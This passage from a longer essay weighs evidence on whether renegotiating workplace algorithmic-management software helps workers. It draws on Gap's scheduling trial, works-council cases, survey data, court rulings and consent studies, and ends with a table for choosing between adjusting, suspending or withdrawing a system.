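The effect on the business was larger. The 2018 report put the rise in median sales at 7% and the rise in sales per hour of labour at 5%, or $6.20. *Doing Well by Doing Good*, a 2022 analysis of the same trial, gives a smaller sales increase of 3.3%. It compares stores according to the group they were assigned to, whether or not their managers followed the practices, which prevents the most diligent managers from flattering the result. Labour fell by 1.8%, so sales per hour of labour rose by a factor of

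1.033 ÷ 0.982 ≈ 1.052, or about 5%.

In *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, the American research organisation Equitable Growth attributes the gains to greater effort and less lateness.

However, saving on labour can reduce staff income. In the second quarter of 2016, staff in the stores with the new practices worked about an hour and a half less per week than those in the comparison stores. About half of the part-time staff in both groups wanted more hours at Gap. Some of the lost hours were voluntary, because people used the app to give away shifts. The 77 employees with the soft guarantee went from an average of 21 hours a week to 26, but they were older and had been at Gap longer than other part-timers. A trial that measured only predictability would have missed these differences in income.

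### Which of Gap's changes were settings

The trial is weaker evidence about changing software. Gap's scheduling program kept producing schedules as before, and managers who adopted the new practices usually overrode part or all of those schedules, so the steadier shifts were the managers' work. The extra staff hours came from a budget decision, and the shift-swapping app was an additional program.

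Shortly before the trial, Gap abolished on-call shifts in all its American stores. These were tentative shifts that a manager could cancel a few hours before they began. Gap changed its scheduling program so that managers could not schedule them, and they disappeared immediately. Gap also told managers to publish schedules two weeks ahead, but this took longer to become routine, and compliance was very low in three stores that changed managers often. Giving two weeks' notice is probably harder than ending on-call shifts, but the contrast suggests that a limit built into software can be more dependable than an instruction. Both changes also applied to the comparison stores, so the trial cannot show how much they helped staff or affected sales.

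A scheduling program could produce some of the steadiness that Gap's managers created by hand, for example by including a penalty in its formula for moving someone's usual shift. But changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed inaccurate delivery information, last-minute promotions and visits from company leaders. These all came from head office, and changing the scheduling formula would not prevent them.

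The stores that adopted the five practices introduced them all at once, so the trial does not show which mattered most. Those stores also had launch meetings and monthly staff discussions with the researchers, and that attention may have raised morale. No one renegotiated the schedules in the sense used here. Researchers developed the practices with Gap executives and store managers, and staff had no enforceable agreement.

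Favourable results did not guarantee that Gap would keep the changes. It reduced the notice period from two weeks to ten days when the study ended. According to HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds*, it had not committed to stable scheduling when the results came out. Staff may need some power to make a change last, even if it pays for itself.

### A negotiated design in a laboratory

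*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an OECD experiment that comes closer to testing the procedure. Workers at three German manufacturing firms used a simulated algorithmic management system, which Milanez altered in ways meant to affect the firm's productivity and the quality of workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives then held consultations about the system's design.

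They agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the firm's productivity gains and improved job quality. Eurofound's *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a review of the research, adds that the agreed features supported learning and communication as well as productivity. Features that affected workers' autonomy were the hardest to agree on. That is unsurprising, because a picker who chooses her own route takes a decision away from whoever runs the software, while better communication can help both sides.

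The experiment tested consultation about introducing a simulated system, so it doesn't show how renegotiation works over years of using a real one. Participants had not lost breaks to the system, learned how to get around it or seen a manager use its data for a new purpose. The favourable result also rests on participants' opinions of the design, which could be wrong. Milanez could check those opinions by returning to a firm that had adopted such a design and comparing a year of output and working conditions with what the participants expected.

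German works councils also have legal rights that may influence a consultation even when nobody mentions them. A manager who knows the council could block a monitoring function has a reason to compromise early. The same discussion might go differently in an American warehouse without a union. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

### Whether workers with more influence fare better

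Surveys cover real workplaces and far more people than experiments do, but they are worse at isolating causes. *Computer in command*, by the European think tank FEPS and its Nordic partners, surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% of workers experienced at least one form of algorithmic management.

Eurofound reproduces the survey's estimates of how algorithmic management relates to six aspects of work. The table compares people who had little influence over how their employer introduced technology with people who had a lot. A positive number means more algorithmic management goes with more of the aspect listed in the left-hand column.

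| Aspect of work | Little influence | Much influence |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Trust | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Job satisfaction and motivation | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Workload | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Stress | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Job insecurity | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Among workers with a lot of influence, algorithmic management is no longer associated with lower autonomy, trust or satisfaction. Its links with workload and stress are about half as strong, but its link with job insecurity is no weaker. Transparency seems to help less with stress, as the estimated link falls only from 0.22 among workers who reported little transparency to 0.18 among those who reported a lot. Eurofound concludes that consultation and influence are not enough on their own to address the health and safety risks.

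One possible explanation is that employers concede some things more readily than others. Explaining its software or letting pickers question an instruction costs a warehouse little, but a lighter workload may require more staff. If so, renegotiation would improve workers' sense of control more than it would reduce their tiredness, unless the agreement also covers targets and staffing.

Call centres provide some evidence about limits on how managers use data. Eurofound describes a 2020 study in which Doellgast and O'Brady surveyed 1,894 call-centre workers with union representation and interviewed others. Workers who considered their union effective reported less burnout. The interviews suggested that unions had achieved this by using contract terms, grievances and informal campaigns to press employers to monitor fairly and to use the results for training. With such limits, the software may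 still record the same calls, but a bad score leads to coaching instead of a warning.

Similarly, an older survey of 347 agents in two British call centres, also described by Eurofound, found less reported exhaustion and depression where monitoring was meant to develop agents' skills. In both studies, the exhaustion could instead have shaped the answers, since people who are already exhausted may judge the union and the monitoring more harshly.

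Employers may also lose little output by monitoring less. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) cites three meta-analyses which found that automated monitoring does not consistently improve performance, though it does affect stress. Long-term studies in real workplaces are lacking, and averages pooled across many jobs may not apply to a particular one.

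Equitable Growth surveyed unionised American workers about contract terms that deal directly with this kind of software (*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, 2026). Union members are well placed to report whether supervisors respect these terms. But a survey of union members alone cannot show how they would have fared without a contract, so it is more useful for learning which terms work in practice than for measuring how much harm they prevent.

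### A works council that could not predict the result

Even people with strong rights can struggle to judge whether a new setting would help. *Algorithmic Management in the Food Delivery Sector* is a case study of a large German delivery company. Researchers held 14 interviews in 2022 and 2023 with 11 people, including couriers, works council members, managers and a union secretary. The company's app assigns orders, directs couriers along their routes and tracks them continually.

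The works council wanted a say in how often the app records a courier's location. Longer intervals would mean less surveillance, but a council member did not know what other effects they would have. The app might assign couriers worse orders, or possibly better ones. The council had called in an outside IT expert, and some members and couriers had used their programming skills to investigate the app, but they still could not find out, and management did not tell them.

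A short trial could have tested the effect of longer intervals. The company could have lengthened them in a randomly chosen half of its delivery districts, then swapped the two groups after two weeks. The works council could then have compared how far couriers rode for each order, how long they waited and how much they earned. The trial would have required cooperation from the company, which had offered little. The researchers describe relations between the two sides as hostile, and the works council accused management of withholding information.

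The couriers interviewed widely accepted tracking as part of the job, and complained more about poor navigation and badly calculated arrival times. The council gave priority to shift distribution, pay, equipment and the size of the delivery area. The researchers found no automated punishment of slow couriers, but could not rule out that managers used the data informally. One courier feared that the app kept a profile of him and might send him unattractive orders if he made mistakes or became "rebellious". Such a fear can cause stress even if no profile exists, and changing the settings would not relieve it unless couriers could verify the change.

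The council also found that it could press the company on unrelated matters by refusing consent to software changes, because a delivery platform depends on frequent updates. Counting only the settings that changed would therefore underestimate what the right to refuse can achieve. But blocking an update might hurt the couriers too, for example if it contained better navigation.

The researchers suggest that works councils focus more on regulating a system's effects, such as workload, working hours, staffing and safety. For example, an agreement could limit how far a courier rides in a shift and leave the tracking interval to the company's engineers. If the engineers misjudged the interval, the company would have to correct it to stay within the limit. The council would no longer need to predict how the software will behave, but it would need reliable figures on distance.

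### Why negotiating employers may look better than they are

Employers who negotiate differ from those who refuse, which makes a simple comparison between them misleading. Imagine 100 employers, half of them considerate and half harsh. At the considerate ones, 10% of workers are exhausted, and at the harsh ones 30% are. Negotiation has no effect on these figures, but 40 of the considerate employers negotiate and only 10 of the harsh ones do. If all the employers are the same size, the share of exhausted workers is

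with negotiation: (40 × 10% + 10 × 30%) ÷ 50 = 14%

without negotiation: (10 × 10% + 40 × 30%) ÷ 50 = 26%.

A survey would find far less exhaustion where employers negotiate, although negotiation had achieved nothing.

Much of the encouraging evidence does not separate the effects of consulting workers from existing differences between employers. Eurofound cites OECD surveys in finance and manufacturing, in which employers who consulted workers or their representatives were more likely to report that AI had improved performance and working conditions. The 43% of employers in finance and 45% in manufacturing who had consulted anyone may have been better employers already.

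Even closely matched cases can differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Eurofound describes a comparison of two car-industry companies that used similar software to allocate tasks and monitor performance. The Italian company involved its workers, who had more autonomy and better health and safety. The Belgian company imposed its system, and its workers had less autonomy and more stress. But the Belgian company also had high turnover and many temporary staff, whereas the Italian workforce was stable. This could also help explain the results, because temporary workers have good reason to be anxious whatever the software does and little reason to spend time redesigning it.

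Selection can also hide a benefit. Unions may demand talks first where software is doing the most harm. Workplaces with an agreement could then look worse than others even if the agreement had helped.

Good results may depend on conditions that many workplaces lack. Case studies from several continents, published by the United Nations labour agency (ILO, 2025), suggest that negotiations over AI are more effective where employers cannot easily avoid them and workers have support to speak as a group. An employer might avoid negotiations by moving work to a site without a union, for example. In Germany, Stettes (2024) analysed a 2022 company survey and found that works councils could ease conflicts over digital and environmental change only under certain conditions.

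An employer with many sites could largely avoid the selection problem by randomizing the order in which they renegotiate. Suppose a company promises to renegotiate picking targets at 20 warehouses but has enough staff to handle only five at a time. If it draws lots for the order, it can fairly compare the warehouses that have finished with those still waiting, and every site still gets its turn. To separate the effect of renegotiation from that of consultation, the company could let the waiting sites hold consultations.

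### What negotiation costs

The cost of holding talks is separate from the cost of any changes they lead to. Suppose the warehouse employs 200 pickers, each working 1,600 hours a year at €20 an hour, for a yearly wage bill of €6.4 million. If ten people meet for two hours a month to review the software, their 240 hours a year cost €7,200, at an average of €30 an hour because some of them are managers. Five days of an outside expert's time at €1,200 a day add €6,000. The total is €13,200, or about 0.2% of the pickers' wages.

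If the agreed target reduces the number of items picked per hour by 5%, the warehouse needs 1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.053 times as many hours to ship the same number of orders, which adds about €337,000 in wages. This lower target costs about 25 times as much as the talks. An employer that objects to the expense of meetings may therefore be objecting to the concessions it expects to make in them.

But the pickers may already have been bearing part of that €337,000 cost. If they kept up the old pace by working through unpaid breaks, the warehouse was getting that work for free, and under the new target it has to pay for it. Fewer injuries and resignations would offset some of the rest, though nobody can say how much without a study of the kind described above.

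The figures for the talks could also be much higher. At Kaiser Permanente, negotiators spent thousands of hours before discussing any particular system's settings. The German couriers' council needed court proceedings and arbitration as well as an expert, because management resisted. Training representatives also costs money, and workers lose the benefit when a trained representative leaves. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) argues for technical support for unions and works councils. Councils that use the same product could also share an expert, which would lower the cost for each.

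Gap's direct costs were low. It spent about $31,200 on extra staff hours, while Williams and colleagues estimate that the 19 stores took in $2.9 million more over 35 weeks. The gain in profit was smaller, because Gap had to buy the additional clothes it sold. The $31,200 excludes the time managers spent on the new practices and the researchers' work. Williams and colleagues warn that adopting the practices company-wide might require Gap to upgrade or replace its scheduling software.

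Talks are harder for small employers to justify, because their cost does not shrink with the workforce. In the invented shop, the schedule with fewer short nights costs €300 more a week, or €15,600 a year. A €13,200 review would nearly double that cost. The shop would do better with a simple rule from a sector-wide agreement, or a weight that the vendor has already tested with other shops.

The €300 figure may be wrong, because the scheduling program counts only wages. Williams and colleagues argue that scheduling algorithms leave out the hidden costs of unstable schedules, and the Gap results suggest that lost sales can be among them. If rested staff sell more, the schedule with the higher wage bill could cost the shop less overall. The shop could test this by alternating the two schedules every month for a year and comparing sales, sick days and resignations as well as wages.

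## Cases in which renegotiation is the wrong remedy

Renegotiation is slow, leaves out anyone who does not take part, and usually ends with the system still running. Any of these can make it the wrong response to a particular harm. For example, a shop can reasonably spend a year alternating two schedules if the worst outcome is tired staff and lost sales, but not if one of the schedules might cause someone to lose a job or be seriously injured.

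### Harm that cannot wait for a review

According to *Algorithmic Management*, a guide from UNI, the global federation of service-sector unions, Amazon has tracked workers' time off task and used the records to dismiss workers automatically, through messages to their scanners. Suppose the software in the invented warehouse does the same to eight pickers a month, and staff suspect that faulty scanners cause some of the gaps in the records.

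The tracker also catches people who leave their work to colleagues, which is a reason to adjust it. Allowing longer gaps, or ignoring gaps during scanner faults, might remove most of the mistakes. But if the next review is six months away, the software will dismiss 48 people before then. If one in twelve of these decisions is wrong, four people will lose their jobs unfairly, and a later apology will not cover the rent they missed.

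The warehouse can pause the dismissals and keep the tracker running. If a manager spends three hours on each case at €40 an hour, six months of cases cost €5,760, or about nine weeks' pay for one picker. That is cheap even if the pause prevents only one wrongful dismissal, but it prevents none if the manager confirms whatever the software proposes.

When people are in physical danger, some countries let worker representatives stop the work themselves. The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work* describes a rule that applies when a safety representative believes that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and that nothing else can avert it. She may then halt work until the authority decides whether it can continue. She may stop only as much work as she considers necessary, and must report the stop and her reasons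 to the employer without delay. She is not liable for the employer's losses.

If routing software sent forklifts down aisles where people were picking, she could stop the forklifts but would have no reason to stop work at the packing tables. The right to stop work is poorly suited to a target that wears out people's backs over several months, because the danger is not immediate on any particular day. It also does not cover unfair dismissals. Karimova (2026) points out in *AI Systems at Work* that international labour standards also protect individuals who leave work that puts them in imminent and serious danger. This does not protect the colleague who takes over a picker's route after she walks out.

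New South Wales has extended its safety law to explicitly cover algorithms and AI used at work. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* describes the changes, which were approved in February 2026 and aim to prevent these systems from putting workers at risk. Most were to take effect only after guidelines were published.

French judges can suspend a system when an employer has skipped a required consultation, even if nobody is in danger. Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) concerns CS Group, an IT company that wanted to replace a program for recording employees' skills with two new ones. Only two business units had used the old program, but the new ones would cover all employees. The judge accepted that the old program already used AI and found little evidence that the new ones did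 much more. But managers planned to use the new data in annual appraisals and to choose people for projects, which would affect working conditions. The judge therefore ordered the company to consult its central works council and to suspend the new programs until it had done so.

Ignoring either order would have cost €500 a day for up to 90 days, so ignoring both would have cost at most €90,000. The stop gave staff time and information but no veto over the programs.

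The law firm CMS covers similar cases in *Déploiement de l’IA*, *Intelligence artificielle* and *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*. In February 2025 the Nanterre court ruled that a pilot that had run for months counted as a first use and so required consultation. That July a court in Créteil suspended generative AI tools at a press group. But judges in Paris required no consultation for a new version of a personnel chatbot or for Microsoft's Copilot 365. In the chatbot case, neither the technology nor the functions had changed in a way likely to affect staff. A French works council may therefore have no grounds to pause an update that looks minor, even if staff later find that it harms them.

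An employer can pause a system without later withdrawing it. Two Swedish health districts stopped a new patient-record system, which was not an AI system, three days after its launch in November 2024, according to heise online's *Scrapping the millennium*. One of them, Västra Götalandsregionen, signed an agreement with the vendor, Oracle, for the duration of the pause, and was still issuing instructions for testing logins in May 2026. Employers that buy software should agree on such terms in advance, including who pays during a pause and what the vendor has to repair.

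### Practices that some people want to ban

Adjusting software that infers emotions may not answer objections to it. A call centre, for example, might score how cheerful or angry its agents sound. Staff representatives could negotiate to have the scores used only for coaching and deleted after a week. They could also demand that the company stop scoring emotions altogether.

Two agreements described by UNI support letting local negotiators decide on monitoring instead of banning it. In 2018 Italian unions and Partesa, a company in the Heineken group, agreed on limits for an app that responds to drivers' behaviour and emotions. The app may record speed and acceleration, warn drivers about unsafe driving and ask yes-or-no questions about road safety, but Partesa may not use the data to discipline drivers or monitor their performance. American football players' 2020 agreement allows much more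 intimate measurement. A joint committee can approve sensors for heart rate and skin temperature, and any money from selling the data counts towards the pool for players' pay. A ban on all such monitoring would take these choices away from people who seem able to bargain over them.

The case for a ban rests partly on accuracy. If a voice score does not measure anger, no threshold can make it fair, and the errors may fall mostly on people who are autistic or speak with an unfamiliar accent. Bargaining power matters too. Football players are hard to replace and have a strong union, whereas a call-centre agent may accept emotion scoring because she cannot afford to lose the job. Once one employer has won this concession for little in return, its competitors have a reason to demand it too. Karimova adds that such bans protect privacy and autonomy and can prevent some discrimination.

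Fixed bans still require interpretation. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work has an exception for medical and safety reasons, so someone has to decide whether a driver's app qualifies. Switzerland prohibits systems that monitor employees' behaviour but permits those that check performance, and its data protection commissioner concedes that the two are often hard to separate.

The Communications Workers of America, an American union, campaigned with Santander employees in Texas, who had no union contract, against a program that rated their tone of voice. UNI reports that Santander first modified the program, then in January 2018 stopped using it as the main evaluation tool.

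A ban is the better default for emotion scoring, because few workers could refuse as effectively as the football players. Local agreements can then add stricter limits and, if the employer can show that the device prevents accidents, settle the details of safety exceptions.

### Whether workers can consent

An employer might prefer to let each worker decide. In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues discussed this option with 15 people, including managers, legal professionals, AI developers and union organisers. They asked the participants to imagine an app that collects data from their work computer and a wearable sensor, then tells them about their wellbeing. In this scenario, using the app is voluntary, but managers encourage it.

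The researchers borrowed five criteria from work on sexual consent, which says that consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. The app could fail all five. A worker who fears disappointing her manager is not choosing freely, and one tick box may cover every kind of data. She may not know who sees the results or how to withdraw. Her manager's encouragement makes it hard to tell whether she is enthusiastic. The researchers had suggested a conversation in which workers could raise concerns with their manager and a developer, but one participant compared this to "outing yourself as someone with concerns".

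Participants proposed many adjustments, such as separate permissions for each function, no penalty for refusing, group discussions instead of private ones, and not telling managers who had signed up. One participant preferred to drop the app and receive $500 to spend on health, without the employer learning how they spent it. This is a good argument against the app, because the employer could support workers' health without collecting their data. The app would have to offer something the money could not buy, such as an early warning of stress that workers don't notice themselves.

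Most of the study's participants worked in technology, and they judged a hypothetical product. People with fewer job options probably find it harder to refuse, so the study may understate the problem for warehouse pickers. Chowdhary and colleagues leave open whether workers can meaningfully consent to such monitoring. UNI is firmer about the sale of workers' data, for which it considers individual consent insufficient. A collective decision means no worker has to refuse alone, but the majority can use it against a minority.

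### When most of the staff gain

Suppose a larger branch of the invented shop has 40 staff and 40 closing shifts to fill each week. Five staff look after a child or parent in the evenings and are exempt, so the other 35 work about 1.14 closing shifts each per week (40 ÷ 35). A new rule in the scheduling program gives everybody exactly one. Each of the 35 now works one fewer closing shift every seven weeks, while each of the five carers has to work one every week. The total stays the same, the program's measure of fairness improves, and staff approve the rule by 35 votes to five.

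The 35 colleagues have a legitimate complaint, because the exemption gives them extra late evenings. The shop could keep the exemption and compensate them with a supplement for closing shifts. But a carer cannot leave her father alone one evening a week while the two sides discuss the supplement, so the shop should restore the old rule during the talks. Each colleague would then work one extra closing shift every seven weeks.

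A vote shows how many people prefer a rule, but not how much each person gains or loses. Negotiators can correct for this by agreeing that certain burdens need the consent of the people who would bear them. But if any five people could veto any change, five who merely liked their old hours could block an improvement for everyone else. The veto should cover only serious harms that the group cannot reasonably avoid.

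Courts can also protect a minority that would lose a vote. The riders in the Deliveroo case in Bologna did not have to show that most of their colleagues disliked the system. If most of the shop's carers are women, the new rule might be indirect sex discrimination under EU or British law, unless the employer can justify it.

### People who have no seat at the table

Staff and managers can also reach an agreement that suits them both but harms someone else. For example, a hospital might use software that warns nurses when a patient may be deteriorating. In a typical week, 20 patients deteriorate, and the software sends 200 alerts that identify 19 of them. The nurses are exhausted by false alarms and ask for a higher threshold, which would produce 80 alerts and identify 17 of the 20. Managers agree, but nobody has consulted the patients, and the software will now miss three deteriorating patients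 a week instead of one.

The change could still help patients if nurses respond better to fewer alerts. Suppose they now reach 80% of the flagged patients in time, and would reach 95% with the higher threshold:

now: 19 × 0.80 = 15.2 patients

with the higher threshold: 17 × 0.95 ≈ 16.2 patients.

If the response rate rose only to 85%, the figure would fall to about 14.5. The higher threshold helps patients only if nurses reach more than about 89% of those flagged, and the hospital cannot find out by negotiating whether they will. It should test the threshold on a few wards, and someone responsible for patient safety should have to approve the result. Switching the alerts off would probably be worse than either setting.

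Job applicants have even less influence, because they can never ask to reopen an agreement about the software that screens them. Suppose recruiters face 2,000 applications, and the works council agrees that software may reject the lower-scoring half unread. The recruiters' workload falls, but the 1,000 rejected applicants cannot tell that a score was responsible. A tired recruiter might have treated them no better, which is a reason to improve the software instead of abandoning it. The employer should suspend automatic rejection until recruiters have read a random sample of 100 rejected applications. If they would have interviewed five of those applicants, the software is probably turning away about 50 suitable people in each round.

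Involving outsiders may achieve little if they join late. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied documents about three American public-sector systems, including the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to assess reports of child neglect and abuse. They argue that purchasing and design decisions had ruled out options before any engagement with the community began.

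### When participation makes a harmful system look acceptable

Some critics think inviting more people to take part can make matters worse. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which organisers use people's involvement to make an unjust project look fair.

1. The organiser decides what people may discuss, which is usually how a system should work and seldom whether it should exist. Kochan and colleagues observed the same pattern in companies that ask frontline staff about AI tools.

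2. People who take part cannot easily refuse. The study of the wellbeing app supports this for individual workers. It is much less true of a German works council that can block a monitoring system.

3. The official record leaves out the most fundamental objections. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap". An agency can count attendance and sort comments into themes, but a demand not to use the system at all fits none of its categories. They base this on 22 documents, and chose their cases to show different forms of the problem, so the study cannot establish how common it is.

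4. The organiser then presents the record as evidence of consent. Sloane and colleagues give the example of cities that require workshops before they approve a building project, where experts may ignore what residents tell them. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, also warns that weak forms of participation can legitimise existing authority.

5. The people affected end up worse off than if the organiser had imposed the system openly. This premise has the least evidence behind it. To test it, researchers would have to compare equally harmful systems and find out whether people who were consulted resist less. Staff who could not have stopped the system anyway may lose only their time by taking part, and may get some of the harm reduced.

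The objection is most convincing against consultation, because renegotiation includes the power to refuse, which undermines the second premise. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) go further in *Co-Producing AI*, proposing that affected communities have veto rights throughout a system's life. They developed the proposal through four workshops with 20 participants, mostly researchers and professionals, and have not tested whether it works. One participant pointed out that people could attend monthly meetings only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

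The history the critics cite also supports collective bargaining. Pandey and Saxena point out that UTOPIA, an early Scandinavian project, led to a legal agreement backed by unions, whose power did not depend on the employer's goodwill. But a works council that signs an agreement it does not understand can make a bad system look legitimate, perhaps more effectively than a suggestion box could.

Sloane and colleagues would keep participation but treat it as work, with consent, pay and a way to opt out, and would design each consultation for its setting. They also recommend that organisers who promise justice commit to a long partnership. *Participatory AI* (2025) similarly treats resistance as something people may need alongside participation when the other side has far more power. Staff representatives can follow this advice by taking part while keeping their right to strike or sue. They should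 also insist that the minutes record any demand to withdraw the system and the employer's reasons for refusing.

### Choosing between adjustment, suspension and withdrawal

A Norwegian safety representative has to judge how serious and immediate a danger is, whether anything else would avert it, and how much work has to stop. The same considerations, along with bargaining power, can guide decisions about other harms.

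1. **Severity and reversibility.** If the system could cause serious harm before the next review, and nobody could undo it, suspend the function responsible. A credible report is enough, because finding the cause may take longer than the harm does. First check that whatever replaces the function is not more dangerous.

2. **Available settings.** Look for a setting that would remove the harm, and for a way to verify that it has. If there is none, withdraw that use of the system or have the vendor rebuild it.

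3. **Bargaining power.** Ask whether the people harmed could refuse a bad compromise. If they could not, someone independent should approve the change, such as an inspector, an arbitrator or a patient-safety officer.

4. **Adjustment.** In the remaining cases, change the setting and fix a date for checking the result.

| Case | Harm before the next review | Possible fix | Can the people harmed refuse? | Response |
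|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer picking routes | Fatigue and missed breaks | A lower target | Yes, through the works council | Adjust |
| Automatic dismissals | Lost jobs and income | Remove the software's permission to dismiss | Hardly, once dismissed | Suspend at once; managers decide |
| Scoring agents' anger | Unfair scores and stress | None, if the score does not measure anger | Rarely | Withdraw |
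| Closing shifts for carers | Lost care or lost jobs | An exemption | No, the majority outvotes them | Suspend the new rule, then adjust it |
| Fewer patient alerts | Possibly deaths | A tested threshold | No | Keep the old threshold during an independently reviewed trial |
| Rejecting applications unread | Lost chances that nobody reports | Human checks of rejected applications | No | Suspend until an independent test |

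People will disagree about some of these entries. Fatigue from longer routes, for example, becomes a reason to suspend the target if pickers start getting injured. An employer could also keep adjusting a harmful system indefinitely, with each new setting keeping it in use for another six months. An agreement can prevent this by stating in advance when adjustment has failed. In the warehouse, the two sides could agree that if pickers are still skipping breaks after two changes to the target, the software will stop setting targets.
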